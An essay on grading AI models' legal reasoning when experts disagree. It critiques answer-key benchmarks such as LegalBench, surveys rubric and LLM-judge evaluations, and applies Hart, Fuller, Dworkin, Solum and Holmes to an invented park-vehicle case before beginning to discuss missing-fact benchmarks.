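# Grading AI legal reasoning when the correct answer is contested

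## Why an answer key fails on contested legal questions

Large language models, the AI systems behind products such as ChatGPT and Claude, now answer legal questions for lawyers, courts and the public. Researchers usually test the quality of these answers with a benchmark, a fixed set of questions, called items, that every model answers under the same conditions. Each item has a single recorded correct answer, the gold label. A program compares the model's answer with the label, and the share of matches is the model's accuracy.

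*LegalBench* (Guha, Nyarko and colleagues, 2023) is one of the best-known legal benchmarks that use an answer key. In one item, Alice agrees to sell Bob her bike for $50, and the model must say whether the contract is governed by the common law or the Uniform Commercial Code (UCC), the American statute on sales of goods. The prompt supplies the rule. Bikes are movable and movable things are goods, so the correct answer is "UCC". Anyone who read the rule would give the same answer, so grading against a key works well here.

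Many legal questions are contested, meaning that competent, informed lawyers reach different conclusions without any of them having made a plain mistake. *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (2026) defines "hard" legal questions in almost the same terms and concludes that they have no uncontroversial ground truth to grade against.

Evaluators have tools other than an answer key, and they often combine them. A rubric is a list of criteria, with points, that a grader uses to score one answer. In a side-by-side comparison, the grader picks the better of two answers without giving points. An LLM judge is a language model that grades other models' answers in place of a person.

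### The scooter in the park

In an invented case, adapted from a famous example by the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart, a town bans "vehicles" from its park for the sake of quiet and safety but does not define the word. The town fines a man with a bad knee for riding a slow electric scooter there, and he challenges the fine. In one earlier decision, also invented, the court held that a pram is not a vehicle when someone pushes it through the park, and in another that a motorbike is a vehicle even when its owner wheels it along with the engine off.

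The pram ruling helps the rider. A pram has wheels and carries a person, so those features can't be enough to make something a vehicle. The obvious explanation is that a pram threatens neither quiet nor safety, and a slow electric scooter hardly threatens either. But the court called the motorbike a vehicle even though it was silent and no more dangerous than a heavy suitcase. That suggests the word covers a kind of machine, whatever the machine is doing, and a scooter has a motor. The rider can answer that a motorbike is built for the road and its owner could start it at any moment, while the town can answer that nobody rides a pram. Neither ruling settles the case, so a lawyer who knows both well can still side with either party.

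Suppose twelve lawyers are asked about the case, and seven would uphold the fine while five would quash it (these numbers are also invented). A benchmark then includes the case with the gold label "fine upheld".

An answer key is most obviously unfair to a good answer that reaches the minority conclusion. A model explains what the ban is for, uses the pram case to show that purpose matters, gives a reason why the motorbike case does not reach a scooter, deals with the town's best reply, and quashes the fine. It gets zero, the same score as a model that made up a precedent, and five of the twelve lawyers would get zero too.

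Examiners of human candidates faced this problem long ago. *Grading Open-Text Legal Answers, from Law School Exams to Trustworthy Rubric Judges* (Nagl, 2026) describes the German rule. Since two Federal Constitutional Court decisions in 1991, examiners must not mark a solution as wrong if it is defensible and the candidate has argued it consistently and with weighty reasons. German lawyers call this the candidate's answer latitude. Examiners can still give a defensible answer with thin reasoning fewer points than a strong one. The rule doesn't legally protect language models, but the reason for it applies to grading them too, because a test that fails sound work doesn't measure whether the work is sound.

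An answer key also gives marks for bad reasoning and lucky guesses. "Fine upheld, because a scooter has wheels" earns full marks, although the pram had wheels as well. On a question with two possible answers, a random guess earns them half the time. Guha and colleagues found that models often gave the right outcome more reliably than a sound explanation, even on questions with clear answers. On tasks that asked for the legal outcome of a set of facts, GPT-3.5 averaged 78.0 per cent. When a person with legal training read the model's explanations on the same kind of task, only 58.5 per cent were free of errors, and only 44.2 per cent contained any real analysis rather than restating the rule and the facts. GPT-4 did much better, at 89.9, 82.2 and 79.7 per cent on the same three measures. Both models are long out of date, so the size of the gap is not evidence about current ones, but the outcome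 scores alone would not have revealed that there was a gap. On a contested question, the outcome is even weaker evidence of sound reasoning, since good reasoning can lead to either result.

The key also omits the split among the lawyers, because it records "fine upheld" for the scooter and "UCC" for the bike in the same way. In a benchmark of 100 items, ten might be as contested as the scooter case. Suppose one model gets all ninety clear items right and takes the minority side on the other ten, while another matches the key on every contested item but gets ten clear ones wrong. Both score 90 per cent. A law firm should much prefer the first model, but the accuracy figure doesn't distinguish them. Worse, an answer that calls the case close and explains why matches no label, although that is what a client would most need to hear.

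### Disagreeing about the result and disagreeing about the answer

Experts can disagree about which side should win, as the seven lawyers and the five do, or about how good a given answer is. Either disagreement can occur without the other. A lawyer who would uphold the fine may still think a judgment quashing it is excellent. Two lawyers who would both quash the fine may give the same answer very different grades because only one of them cares much about the missing motorbike case.

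Graders disagree widely about quality even when they agree on the expected result. Nagl reports that 15 or 16 graders each marked the same 15 scripts from a German beginners' mock exam, using a model solution but no points scheme. On a scale from 0 to 18, the highest and lowest grades for a script were 6.47 points apart on average. In a 1968 study, 17 American law professors graded the same essays without a scoring guide. The reliability of a single professor's grade was .58, where 1 would mean perfect agreement, and the reliability of the average of all 17 grades was .96.

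The remedies also differ. Averaging over many graders, or giving them a shared scheme, makes grades more consistent but doesn't settle whether a scooter is a vehicle. Conversely, an evaluator can accept both results in the scooter case and still have graders who disagree about whether an answer deserves six points or twelve.

Confusing disagreement about grading with disagreement about the law leads to misreadings of the evidence. Nagl describes a study by Akarajaradwong and colleagues (2026) of Thai bar-exam essays, in which three examiners interpreted a gap in the grading regulation differently. Of 26 LLM judges, 22 gave scores that matched or came close to the majority reading, and none reproduced the minority reading, although it was defensible. The examiners disagreed about what the same answer deserved, and no candidate had argued for an unpopular result, so the study doesn't show that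 LLM judges punish minority legal conclusions. It does give some reason to worry about how such judges treat minority views in general.

### What a LegalBench score covers

LegalBench collects 162 tasks from 36 sources, and legal professionals designed many of the tasks by hand. They include 112 tasks with two possible answers and another 35 that are multiple choice. Most test interpretation of a short text, such as whether a contract clause gives one party the right to audit the other's records. Others test whether the model can spot a legal issue in a forum post, recall a rule, or apply a stated rule to brief facts. An answer counts as correct only if it exactly matches the label. Where one label is much more common than the other, Guha and colleagues calculate accuracy separately for each label and average the results, so a model gains nothing by always giving the more common answer.

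LegalBench acknowledges that facts are sometimes unclear and "reasonable minds may differ" about the conclusion. It leaves such cases out, treats every task as having an objectively correct answer, and says it does not help evaluate the cases it omits. In one of its examples, a company sells mostly in Texas, has its headquarters in California and a factory in Florida, and a court must find its "principal place of business". Though each state might seem plausible, the answer is California. The Supreme Court has held that the phrase means the place from which the senior officers direct the company, whereas no such ruling exists for the scooter example.

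The benchmark's builders chose to treat every item as having a clear answer, but an occasional item may not have one. In one task, models classify trademarks by how distinctive they are. Claude-1, an early Anthropic model, called the name "Trim" for nail clippers suggestive, and the graders marked that wrong because the name describes what clippers do. The graders are probably right, but trademark lawyers often litigate the line between suggestive and descriptive names.

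Current models do very well on *LegalBench*. On the leaderboard run by the independent testing company Vals AI, updated on October 1, 2026, Claude Fable 5 led with 88.56 per cent, followed by Claude Fable 5.1 with 88.51 and Gemini 4 Argon with 88.30. The model in 38th place had 84.07. GPT-5, from August 2025, was about two and a half points below the leader, so more than a year of new models had raised the top scores very little. It is fair to conclude that the best models reliably read clauses and apply stated rules to clear facts. The scores are almost no evidence of how well models handle contested questions, because *LegalBench* was designed to exclude them.

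Older evidence also suggests that short questions and written argument draw on different abilities. Nagl cites an experiment by Choi and Schwarcz in which law students using GPT-4 gained 29 percentile points on multiple-choice questions and none on essays.

### From labels to graders

One alternative to an answer key is to have the model write a full answer and grade the writing. *Evaluation of Large Language Models in Legal Applications* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes decision tasks, where the model picks or predicts something, from generation tasks, where it writes, and argues that evaluation should rest mainly on generation tasks because lawyers express their reasoning in prose. For years, though, researchers graded that prose with metrics such as ROUGE, which count how much wording an answer shares with a reference text, so the reference served as another kind of answer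 key. On legal summaries, according to Nagl, ROUGE scores correlated with experts' scores at only .13 to .21. A judgment that quashes a fine will also naturally use different words from a reference that upholds it, which lowers its score.

Since 2025 the leading legal benchmarks have turned to criteria that experts write for each task. Vals AI's *VLAIR* report on legal research, from October 2025, also used human graders. Law firms supplied 200 questions with reference answers, and lawyers and law librarians graded the responses without knowing who had produced them. Accuracy counted for 50 per cent of the score, the quality of the cited sources for 40 and presentation for 10. Four AI products scored between 74 and 78 per cent, and a group of practising lawyers working without AI scored 69. The lawyers probably scored lower partly because their answers were short. When asked whether the Federal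 Trade Commission has jurisdiction over nonprofits, for example, they gave the basic definition and one ruling without working through the exceptions, and scored 18 per cent.

Vals AI concedes that legal research does not always have a fully correct answer that can be written in advance, and it let graders use discretion where a reference answer had minor errors or was less complete than ideal. That discretion is sensible, but it would not help in the rider's case, because a reference answer that says "fine upheld" has no minor error in it, and a response that is "substantively incorrect" gets zero on the accuracy scale. Human graders can rely on an answer key just as a program can. Averaging their scores also hides the split again. If one grader gives the quashing answer three points for accuracy and another gives it one, the recorded score is two, which neither of them chose.

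Newer tests are stricter. For Vals AI's *Legal Research Bench*, practising lawyers write the questions, model answers and rubrics, and an LLM judge grades the responses. Each rubric averages about nine items, and the headline figure counts only responses that satisfy every one. In August 2026 Claude Opus 5 led with 55.29 per cent on that measure and scored 90.58 per cent with partial credit. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, which beats Claude Opus 5 on LegalBench, did not get above 33 per cent in any practice area. Skill with search tools must account for some of that, since the models have to find the law themselves. The gap between full and partial credit is even wider on Vals AI's *HLAB-Vals-1.1*, which covers whole pieces of legal work. In November 2026 Gemini 4 Argon met 96.30 per cent of its criteria but fully passed 27.08 per cent of the tasks.

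Vals AI defends the strict count by arguing that a nearly right answer can be more dangerous than a wrong one, because it reads as sound. That argument is persuasive for settled law. But on a contested question, if even one compulsory item names the winner, the strict count fails an answer that takes the minority view, whatever else it gets right.

In the same benchmark, every model does worse on questions that require it to reconcile several authorities, such as conflicting precedents or the laws of different states. Pooled over all models, 20.7 per cent of answers to these questions pass, against 28.4 per cent overall. The pass rates don't show whether models are bad at reconciling authorities or whether some rubrics allow only one reconciliation where a good lawyer could defend another, as with the pram and the motorbike.

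*LegalScope* (Han, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) grades legal arguments without deciding which side is right. It takes 138 issues from 56 Chinese court judgments and turns each into two prompts, one asking the model to support the court's treatment of the issue and one asking it to oppose it. The rubric scores how well the model argues the side it was given. These arguments proved harder to grade automatically than exam questions with reference answers. On the exam questions, the automatic scores had a correlation of .910 with human reviewers' scores (1 would be a perfect match). On the real-case arguments, the correlation with two lawyers' scores was .312. The lawyers reviewed answers to only ten of the case prompts, so the exact figure deserves little weight, but the drop is large.

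## Deciding what would make an answer correct

Before writing a rubric, an evaluator has to decide what earns marks. Legal philosophers have argued since the 1950s about whether a question like the scooter case has a correct answer, and each position implies a different way to grade. The evaluator might accept any of several answers, look for a single correct answer even though nobody can prove it is correct, only reject bad answers, or check a forecast against what the court later does.

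### Hart's open texture

Hart (1958), in *Positivism and the Separation of Law and Morals*, used the example of a ban on vehicles in a park to argue that people could not communicate with a general word like "vehicle" unless it had a core of settled meaning. A car is plainly a vehicle. The word also has a penumbra of debatable cases, such as bicycles, roller skates and toy cars, where it neither clearly applies nor clearly fails to.

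In *Formalism and Rule-Scepticism*, a chapter of his 1961 book *The Concept of Law*, Hart says that rules have an open texture, meaning that at some point a general rule stops settling whether it covers a case. Better drafting can reduce the problem but can't remove it, because legislators can't foresee every combination of facts, and they haven't decided what they want in the cases they didn't foresee. The town in the scooter case decided that quiet and safety matter more than the convenience of drivers, but not whether they matter more than the convenience of a man with a bad knee on a scooter that makes hardly any noise. The judge therefore has to make what Hart calls a "choice between open alternatives".

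Precedents don't remove this uncertainty. Hart points out that a court can narrow an earlier ruling by finding a relevant difference, or widen it by dropping a restriction, and that nobody can list all the possible differences in advance. A court could narrow the invented motorbike ruling to machines built for the road, or widen it to anything with a motor. Still, Hart thought most precedents leave very little doubt, and that people can apply most legal rules to themselves without asking an official.

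Hart also criticised judges who hide the choice by picking out some features of the plain case and insisting that anything with those features falls under the rule, whatever the consequences. An example is "A scooter has a motor, so it is a vehicle." A grader who follows Hart would mark down this reasoning even though she accepts the result.

Hart's *Discretion* (2013), which he wrote for a Harvard discussion group in 1956, describes a judge's choice as much more disciplined than doing as she likes. Shaw, in *H. L. A. Hart's Lost Essay* (2013), explains that Hart placed discretion between whim and the mechanical use of rules. Someone who orders a martini because he likes martinis isn't exercising discretion, and neither is someone who sharpens a pencil with a knife instead of a spoon.

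Hart's main example is a young hostess who must decide whether to put out the old silver knives, which are beautiful but heavy and blunt, when an elderly judge with shaky hands is coming to dinner. Some results, such as an ugly table or miserable guests, would be clearly bad, but no decision is clearly right and no rule ranks beauty against comfort. She works out what might happen, asks an experienced friend and settles on a compromise, which people would more naturally call wise than correct. Hart thought judges need this kind of judgment wherever "reasonable and honest men may differ, however well informed of the facts", which is almost exactly the definition of a contested question. His examples of cases that the drafters of a ban on vehicles in a park would not have foreseen include a scooter.

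The hostess can defend her decision in two ways. She can justify it by explaining how she weighed the considerations, or she can point to the success of the dinner, which Hart calls vindication. A decision can be justified even if the dinner goes badly, so a grader who follows Hart's theory would mark the justification. In the scooter case, the grader would accept either result and give credit for identifying the competing interests, using both precedents and explaining why one interest outweighs the other.

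This helps only so much because, as Shaw notes, Hart never says in detail what makes a reason rational. A grader learns what to look for but not how to tell a strong weighing of reasons from a weak one. Hart did say that the considerations a person may properly take into account depend on their office. A judge interpreting the ban can't consider everything that a councillor redrafting it could. An evaluator should therefore tell the model which role to take, since "the town should exempt people with bad knees" is a poor ground for a judgment, even though it is a useful suggestion to the council.

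### Fuller's objection

Lon Fuller, a law professor at Harvard, replied to Hart in the same issue of the *Harvard Law Review*. In *Positivism and Fidelity to Law* (1958), Fuller denies that judges can apply even the core of a word without thinking about what the rule is for. Everyone knows that the ban covers a noisy car, but only because a noisy car would defeat the rule's purpose, whether that was quiet or safety. People see this so quickly that they don't notice they have thought about purpose.

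Fuller tests the point with a Second World War truck, in perfect working order, that some residents want to mount on a pedestal in the park as a memorial. Others object, citing the ban on vehicles. The truck is a vehicle by any dictionary definition, yet it is hard to believe that the rule covers it. In another example, a statute makes it an offence to sleep in a railway station. One man falls asleep sitting upright while waiting for a delayed train. Another settles down for the night with a pillow and blanket, but the police arrest him before he falls asleep. Only the first man has slept, but Fuller asks whether a judge who frees him and fines the second has been unfaithful to the law. He plainly thinks not.

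The examples are convincing, so an answer that stops at a dictionary definition of "vehicle" should fail, whichever side it takes. But purpose does not settle the scooter case, since the court called the motorbike a vehicle even with its engine off. The word "safety" also doesn't specify how much risk to walkers is too much.

That last difficulty is Hart's point about unsettled aims, which Fuller's article hardly addresses. According to Shaw, Hart argued from lawmakers' limited foresight and unsettled aims in his 1956 essay and again in 1961, but his April 1957 lecture, which became the 1958 article, used the park ban mainly to show that words are vague. Fuller was responding to the 1958 version, which is the weaker argument.

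### Dworkin's right-answer thesis

Hart also faces a dilemma, according to Lacey's *The Path Not Taken* (2013), over whether any standards that constrain a judge's discretion are part of the law. If they are, the law may extend well beyond its rules. Ronald Dworkin built a theory on that possibility. His right-answer thesis is that hard cases almost always have a correct answer, even if nobody can prove which it is.

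*No Right Answer?* (Dworkin, 1978) begins with an invented statute that makes "sacrilegious contracts" invalid. Tom and Tim sign a contract on a Sunday, and Tom sues to enforce it. The public is divided about whether a Sunday contract is sacrilegious. Very few legislators thought about the question when they voted, and they are now evenly split on it.

Dworkin starts from the way lawyers talk. He calls "valid contract", "liable" and "crime" dispositive concepts, because whether the concept applies determines which way the judge has a duty to decide. Lawyers assume that such a concept either applies or doesn't, which Dworkin calls bivalence. They may not know whether Tom's contract is valid, just as historians may not know whether Richard III murdered the princes, but there can still be a right answer. On this view, the rider in the scooter case either committed the offence or didn't.

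People who think there is no right answer can deny in two ways that a contract must be either valid or invalid. One is to say that there is a third category. Asking whether Tom's contract is valid or invalid would then be like asking whether a man is young or old when he could be middle-aged. If *p* stands for "the contract is valid", then "the contract is invalid" is a separate proposition, *r*, rather than the negation of *p*, and both can be false. A legal system could work this way by calling a contract "inchoate" when one party is between sixteen and twenty, and letting the judge decide whether to enforce it.

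Dworkin replies that our law doesn't seem to have a category between valid and not valid. Lawyers treat "not valid" as the negation of "valid", and they have no word for an act that falls between criminal and not criminal. A judge may have a duty to enforce a contract, a duty to refuse, or neither, but it does not follow that there are three kinds of contract.

On the other version, there is no third category, but sometimes neither *p* nor its negation is true. For example, a man may be at an age where it would be a mistake to say that he is middle-aged and also a mistake to say that he isn't. Dworkin takes this version more seriously and answers three arguments for it.

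The argument from vagueness is that "sacrilegious" has no precise meaning, so the question about Tom's contract has no answer. Dworkin replies that a statute's effect depends on more than its wording. A court might, for example, hold that a vague statute changes the law only in the cases it undisputedly covers. He doesn't recommend that rule, but it would give Tom a definite answer, because his contract would stand. Hart held that rules of interpretation also use general words, so they have an open texture too. Dworkin responds that a court's vague statements about interpretation are further facts to weigh in deciding what the law now is. Hart thinks this weighing can fail to produce a result, while Dworkin thinks it almost never does, and the vagueness of a word like "vehicle" doesn't show who is right.

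The argument from positivism starts from the claim that law exists only because people have created it, for example by enacting a statute. If nobody has enacted anything about Sunday contracts either way, it seems that neither answer can be true. Dworkin replies that there is still an answer. Let *L(p)* mean that somebody has done whatever makes the proposition *p* law. If *p* is true exactly when *L(p)* is true, then whenever *L(p)* is false, *p* is false and its negation is true.

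A positivist can avoid this problem by saying that a proposition is true only if an official act makes it true, and false only if a contrary act makes it false. Dworkin uses a parlour game to show that this position makes sense. Some Dickens scholars discuss David Copperfield as if he were real, but may assert or deny only what follows from the text. Under that rule, the question whether David had an affair with his schoolfriend Steerforth has no answer. If the scholars may instead assert whatever best explains what Dickens wrote, almost every question worth asking has an answer. Dworkin says it is a question of fact whether a given legal system resembles the first game or the second.

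*Deconstructing Dworkin's 'One-Right-Answer' Thesis*, a post on the University of Oxford Faculty of Law's blog, objects that a law that doesn't address a case is different from one that states it doesn't apply. The distinction is fair, but anyone who relies on it has chosen the strict version of the Dickens game and still has to show that courts follow it. The scooter case suggests that they don't, since both sides argue from the two precedents even though neither mentions scooters.

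Dworkin considers the argument from controversy the most influential, and it matters most to a grader. It rests on what he calls the demonstrability thesis, which holds that a proposition can't be true if people could still rationally dispute it once they knew all the physical facts and all the facts about what people do and think. If the thesis were true, a split among well-informed lawyers would itself show that there was no right answer.

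Dworkin says the thesis follows only if there are no other kinds of fact, and he offers the freer Dickens game as a counterexample. The players often agree, and when they don't, they can rank one another's arguments and tell a good objection from a bad one. If a sceptic who says there is nothing to be right about joins the game, he will soon have his own view about Steerforth and be able to give reasons for it. He has no reason to abandon that view when he returns to criticising the game. For law, Dworkin's test is whether the best justification of the settled law makes a better case for a proposition than for its opposite.

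We can apply the test to the invented park ban. One theory is that the ban covers anything that threatens quiet or safety, which explains the pram ruling but not the motorbike ruling. A second theory, that it covers machines with motors, explains both rulings and means the scooter is banned. A third, that it covers machines built for the road, also explains both but means the scooter is allowed. Since the second and third theories fit these two precedents equally well, Dworkin would tell the judge to look at the rest of the law, such as how other rules treat slow electric machines or people who have trouble walking, and then ask which theory is better as a matter of political morality. He would expect one of them to be better, though he would not expect the twelve lawyers to agree on which.

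### Ties and rival theories

Dworkin admits that ties are possible. Nothing in the novel makes one blood type more likely than another for David Copperfield, so even the freer game has no answer to the question of which he had. In a young legal system with few rules, he says, two theories might fit those rules equally well. In a mature system such a tie would be "so rare as to be exotic", and political morality would probably break it. He adds that nobody can refute him with examples from the law reports, because judges argue in every majority opinion and every dissent that one side has the better case. He is right, but the reports don't support him either, because judges have to decide for somebody and would write that way even if ties were common.

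Farago (1980), in *Judicial Cybernetics*, argues that Dworkin makes ties look rarer than they may be by treating different kinds of tie as one. Two sets of arguments can balance within a single theory of the law. Two theories can also be equally good and give opposite results, like the second and third theories of the park ban if nothing else separates them. In other cases no balance is possible, because the theories have no common scale or because one theory contradicts itself. Farago's example is a legal system that treats both property and life as absolute, and so can't settle whether an owner may kill a slave. Dworkin concedes that incommensurable moral theories would be a problem for his thesis. He says that he knows of no successful argument that such theories exist, and that he hasn't shown there couldn't be one.

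Farago points out that a court decides a case in two stages. It decides what the legal concept means, and then whether the facts fall under it. Only the second stage is limited to two results. "Has a motor", "was built for the road" and "threatens quiet or safety" are three of many possible definitions of a vehicle, and a model can reach the right verdict with a definition that no lawyer would defend. Farago reads Dworkin as saying that the correct answer includes the legal rule and the reasoning as well as the winner. If that is the standard, a matching verdict alone does little to show that an answer is correct, and an answer key that records only "fine upheld" is incomplete even if upholding the fine is correct.

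A legal system can also deal with ties by giving them to one side. Dworkin mentions a rule protecting the existing law only to show that vague words needn't leave a question open, and in his own example the rule would favour Tom, the plaintiff. Farago therefore misreads him when he says that Dworkin gives ties to the defendant. Farago is more convincing when he says that we can't learn from a tie-break which side had the better argument.

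But a tie-break can be a rule of law. Many courts say they read doubtful criminal provisions in favour of the accused. If the court in the scooter case does so, the rider has a legal reason to win, and the town has to explain why the motorbike ruling leaves no real doubt. A rubric should credit an answer for either argument.

None of this establishes how often cases lack an answer, and Farago says we have no way to measure that directly. An evaluator who sees twelve good lawyers split seven to five can't tell whether the arguments are tied, the theories can't be compared, or one side is mistaken. She needs a way of marking that works in all three situations.

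### Radical indeterminacy and Solum's reply

Critical legal studies, a movement in American law schools that was at its height in the late 1970s and the 1980s, went much further than Hart. Scholars such as Duncan Kennedy and Mark Tushnet argued that legal materials contain conflicting principles at every level, such as freedom of contract and protection of the weaker party, or following a rule's words and following its purpose. In its strongest form, which not every member of the movement held, the claim is that a skilled lawyer can reconcile a decision for either side with existing law in any case. On this view, lawyers can often predict results because judges share a training and a political outlook, and the rules have little to do with it.

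If the strong claim were true, no verdict would deserve marks for being legally correct, whether on the sale of Alice's bike in LegalBench or on the scooter. A grader could score only how skilfully the model argued. LegalScope already works roughly this way, since it assigns the model a side, but an evaluator can use such a test without believing that every case is open.

Hart had already answered an earlier generation of sceptics. He thought some of them were disappointed absolutists who discovered that rules don't bind in every case and concluded that they don't bind at all. But a promise to visit a friend is binding even though a medical emergency would excuse breaking it and nobody could list every possible excuse in advance.

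The legal theorist Lawrence Solum gave a more exact reply in a 1987 article, *On the Indeterminacy Crisis*. He compares the results a court could reconcile with the law in a given case with all imaginable results. The law is determinate if only one result is legally acceptable, indeterminate if every imaginable result is, and underdeterminate if it rules out some results but leaves more than one open. The critics' argument requires the law to be indeterminate, but most of their examples show only that it is underdeterminate. The court in the scooter case may be free to uphold or quash the fine, but it can't imprison the rider for ten years or make the owner of the pram pay.

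Solum calls a case "hard" only when the choice among acceptable results changes who wins. The scooter case is hard in this sense. If two amounts of damages are both defensible and the plaintiff wins either way, the law is underdeterminate but the case isn't hard.

This suggests that the grader should reject results that the law rules out, and not rank the others by which side wins. That is easier than finding the one right answer, though it can also be uncertain which results the law rules out. Suppose a model answers that the rider should be convicted but the fine cancelled because of his knee. Whether a court could do that depends on its sentencing powers, and the grader shouldn't reject the answer merely because none of the twelve lawyers thought of it. It also helps to ask each lawyer for an acceptable set, which is every conclusion she considers defensible, as well as the one she prefers.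 Several of the seven who would uphold the fine may well think that quashing it is defensible.

### Law as a forecast

Oliver Wendell Holmes, who later joined the US Supreme Court, took a different approach in his 1897 lecture *The Path of the Law*. He defined the law as "the prophecies of what the courts will do in fact". A client who wants to stay out of trouble needs to know what the judge will do, so a theory of hard cases is useful to him only if it helps predict that.

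On this view, the correct answer in the scooter case is whatever the court decides, and a good answer gives the likelihood of each result. The evaluator waits for the ruling and scores the forecast against it. The twelve lawyers' opinions matter only as evidence of how the judge will rule. If she quashes the fine, the seven who expected her to uphold it were wrong.

Hart admired Holmes but rejected the idea that law is nothing more than prediction. In *Formalism and Rule-Scepticism* he imagines a game with an official scorer whose rulings are final. When players call out the score, they are applying the scoring rule, as the scorer does, rather than predicting his ruling. If the score were whatever he said, they would be playing a different game, which Hart calls "scorer's discretion", and the scorer could never make a mistake. Similarly, the prediction theory doesn't help a judge decide whether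 a scooter is a vehicle, because she would have to predict her own decision. According to Shaw, Hart also objected that English courts make only a small part of the law and don't have the final say even over that part, so it would be odd to define all law by what they will do.

These are good objections to a definition of law, but they don't count against forecasting as a task. Hart accepts that where a rule is open-textured, private people "can only predict how courts will decide". The rider is in that position when he asks whether a challenge is worth the money.

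Forecasts have their own drawbacks as a measure of legal reasoning. A model may do well because it knows how a particular judge leans. A single case is also weak evidence, since if a model gave the town a 60 per cent chance of winning, a loss doesn't prove the forecast wrong. And the ruling changes the law that it is supposed to reveal. Farago observes that even a mistaken decision has force as a precedent, and may become the right answer after enough later cases have built on it. So an evaluator should record the date of the law that each item assumes. If the court quashes the fine next year, an answer from this year that upheld the fine was a wrong forecast, but the ruling doesn't show that the answer was wrong about the law when the model wrote it.

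### The marks each theory would give

Philosophers' disagreements about this might not change any scores, so it helps to apply their theories to some sample answers. Suppose one model quashes the scooter fine with careful reasoning, and another upholds it with equal care. A third writes "fine upheld, because a scooter has wheels", and a fourth upholds it by citing a precedent that doesn't exist.

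Hart, Fuller and Dworkin would all give a grader reason to fail the third and fourth answers, because one gets a fact wrong (the pram had wheels) and the other relies on an invented precedent. Both answers would pass under Solum's definitions, which classify only results, since "fine upheld" is an acceptable result. Forecasting is worse, because if the court upholds the fine, both bad answers get full marks and the careful answer that quashed it gets none. An evaluator who adopts Solum's or Holmes's target therefore has to grade the reasoning separately.

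Hart and Solum would give the two careful answers equal marks. Dworkin would say that one of them is almost certainly wrong, and he would allow a grader to believe that she knew which. She might conclude that "built for the road" explains the motorbike ruling better than "has a motor" does, and take marks off the answer that upheld the fine. Dworkin thinks she can do this even though she couldn't prove she was right.

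It is hard to build a benchmark on Dworkin's theory, though, because two graders who apply it may reach opposite conclusions with the same confidence, and the evaluator can then choose between them only by joining the argument herself. Both graders can still mark how well each answer defends its own theory of the ban against the rival one. A grader who followed Hart would mark much the same thing.

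Neither Hart nor Dworkin gives the evaluator grounds for letting the majority decide which answer is correct. General agreement matters to Hart, since plain cases are partly those in which people agree about how to apply a word, but seven lawyers out of twelve do not amount to general agreement. Dworkin holds that an answer can be right even if most lawyers reject it.

He could still treat their votes as evidence. Suppose the two results start out equally likely and each lawyer, deciding independently, has a 60 per cent chance of finding the right one. A split of seven to five then favours the majority by (0.6 ÷ 0.4)², or 2.25 to 1, which makes it about 69 per cent likely to be right. An answer key based on the majority would fail a correct answer in roughly three such cases out of ten. With a split of eleven to one, the same assumptions make the majority about 98 per cent likely to be right.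 The 60 per cent figure is invented, and real lawyers learn from the same books and teachers, so their votes are weaker evidence than this calculation suggests. A near-unanimous vote is therefore a much better reason to fail an answer than a narrow majority, which is a poor reason even on these generous assumptions.

The theories also disagree about an answer that says "the law does not settle this, so the court must choose". Hart would call that accurate, but Dworkin would say that the model has almost certainly mistaken a question that nobody can settle for one that has no answer. Judges normally write in the style of "the law requires the court to quash this fine", but Hart would say that in a contested case this wording disguises a choice. A rubric can avoid taking sides. Both men would accept that good lawyers disagree about the scooter, so it can reward an answer for explaining why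 they do, without adding or deducting marks for the theory of law that the answer assumes.

The grader should mark the model's reasons if the prompt asks for a judgment, and its forecast if the prompt asks for the rider's chances in court. "Is the fine lawful?" could be read either way, so a model that answers as a judge would, with a well-argued decision for the rider, should not lose marks because the grader had a prediction in mind.

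## Separating contested questions from unclear or merely difficult ones

Twelve lawyers can split seven to five on a question that has a clear answer. Some may have missed a statute, or they may have assumed different facts, such as whether a scooter is slow or fast. An evaluator who treats such a question as contested will accept wrong answers as defensible, so she has to find out why the lawyers disagree before deciding how to grade it.

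### Five outcomes

It helps to sort every item into one of five outcomes. The table gives an invented variant of the scooter case for each.

| Outcome | Variant of the scooter case | What a good answer does |
|---|---|---|
| Settled but difficult | The ban borrows its definition of "vehicle" from the county traffic code. The code covers anything with a motor, exempts machines slower than 10 km/h, and withdraws that exemption in parks. | Works through the definitions and answers: the fine stands. |
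| A fact is missing | The ban exempts mobility aids that a doctor has prescribed. The question doesn't mention a prescription. | Asks whether there was one or, if it can't ask, answers for each possibility. |
| The law is unsettled | One appeal court has held that identical bans cover electric scooters. Another of equal rank has held that they don't. Neither binds the town's court. | Sets out both sides, and may then say which it would follow. |
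| A vague standard applies | The ban covers only vehicles that "unreasonably disturb" other visitors. The rider passed a playground slowly, but the children had to stop their game. | Weighs the facts for and against and reaches a view. |
| Experts hold different theories of interpretation | The ban defines a vehicle as "any conveyance with a motor", but its preamble gives its only aim as keeping out noisy and dangerous traffic. | Names the theory it relies on and explains how another theory would change the result. |

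A legal question can be contested because the law is unsettled, the standard is vague, or there are rival theories. A long chain of definitions can make a question difficult, and a missing fact can make it unclear, but neither makes it contested.

Every question leaves some facts out, so the evaluator should first check whether a missing fact could plausibly change the result. The colour of the scooter couldn't, but a prescription could. Next she should look for an authority that decides the point. If she finds one, the question is settled, even if the search took a specialist two days.

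If there is no such authority, she asks whether the lawyers agree on the legal test. If they agree that the test is "unreasonably disturb" but disagree about the playground, they are applying a vague standard. A vague word in the test doesn't make every case open to disagreement, since anyone who races a motorbike through the playground disturbs people unreasonably on any view. If the lawyers can't agree on the test because the authorities conflict or don't address the question, the law is unsettled. If they agree about the authorities but not about whether words or purpose should prevail, she can ask them all to answer again assuming that purpose prevails. If they then agree, their original disagreement came from their theories of interpretation.

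The original scooter case belongs mainly under unsettled law, because the lawyers disagree about what the pram and motorbike rulings stand for. Some of the lawyers may also disagree about how much purpose should count, so the item can carry two labels. Xu, T.Y.S.S and colleagues (2024), in *Through the Lens of Split Vote*, classified the reasons judges at the European Court of Human Rights disagree, and warn that such categories overlap. For example, judges may disagree about whether an applicant is "vulnerable" both because the court has never defined the word and because their values differ.

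### When the model should ask

Missing facts are the easiest of these problems to test, because the evaluator can supply them and see what changes. SG-LegalClarify, a benchmark released in November 2026 by the data company Scale AI and Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), does this on a large scale. Sehwag (2026), in *Scale and Singapore's IMDA Advance AI Evaluation with New Legal Reasoning Benchmark*, reports that legal professionals wrote 1,100 questions across ten areas of Singapore law, 760 of which deliberately omit information that the answer depends on. Each of the 760 has a twin that includes the missing facts, for a total of 1,860 scenarios. The model can ask a simulated user questions before it answers.

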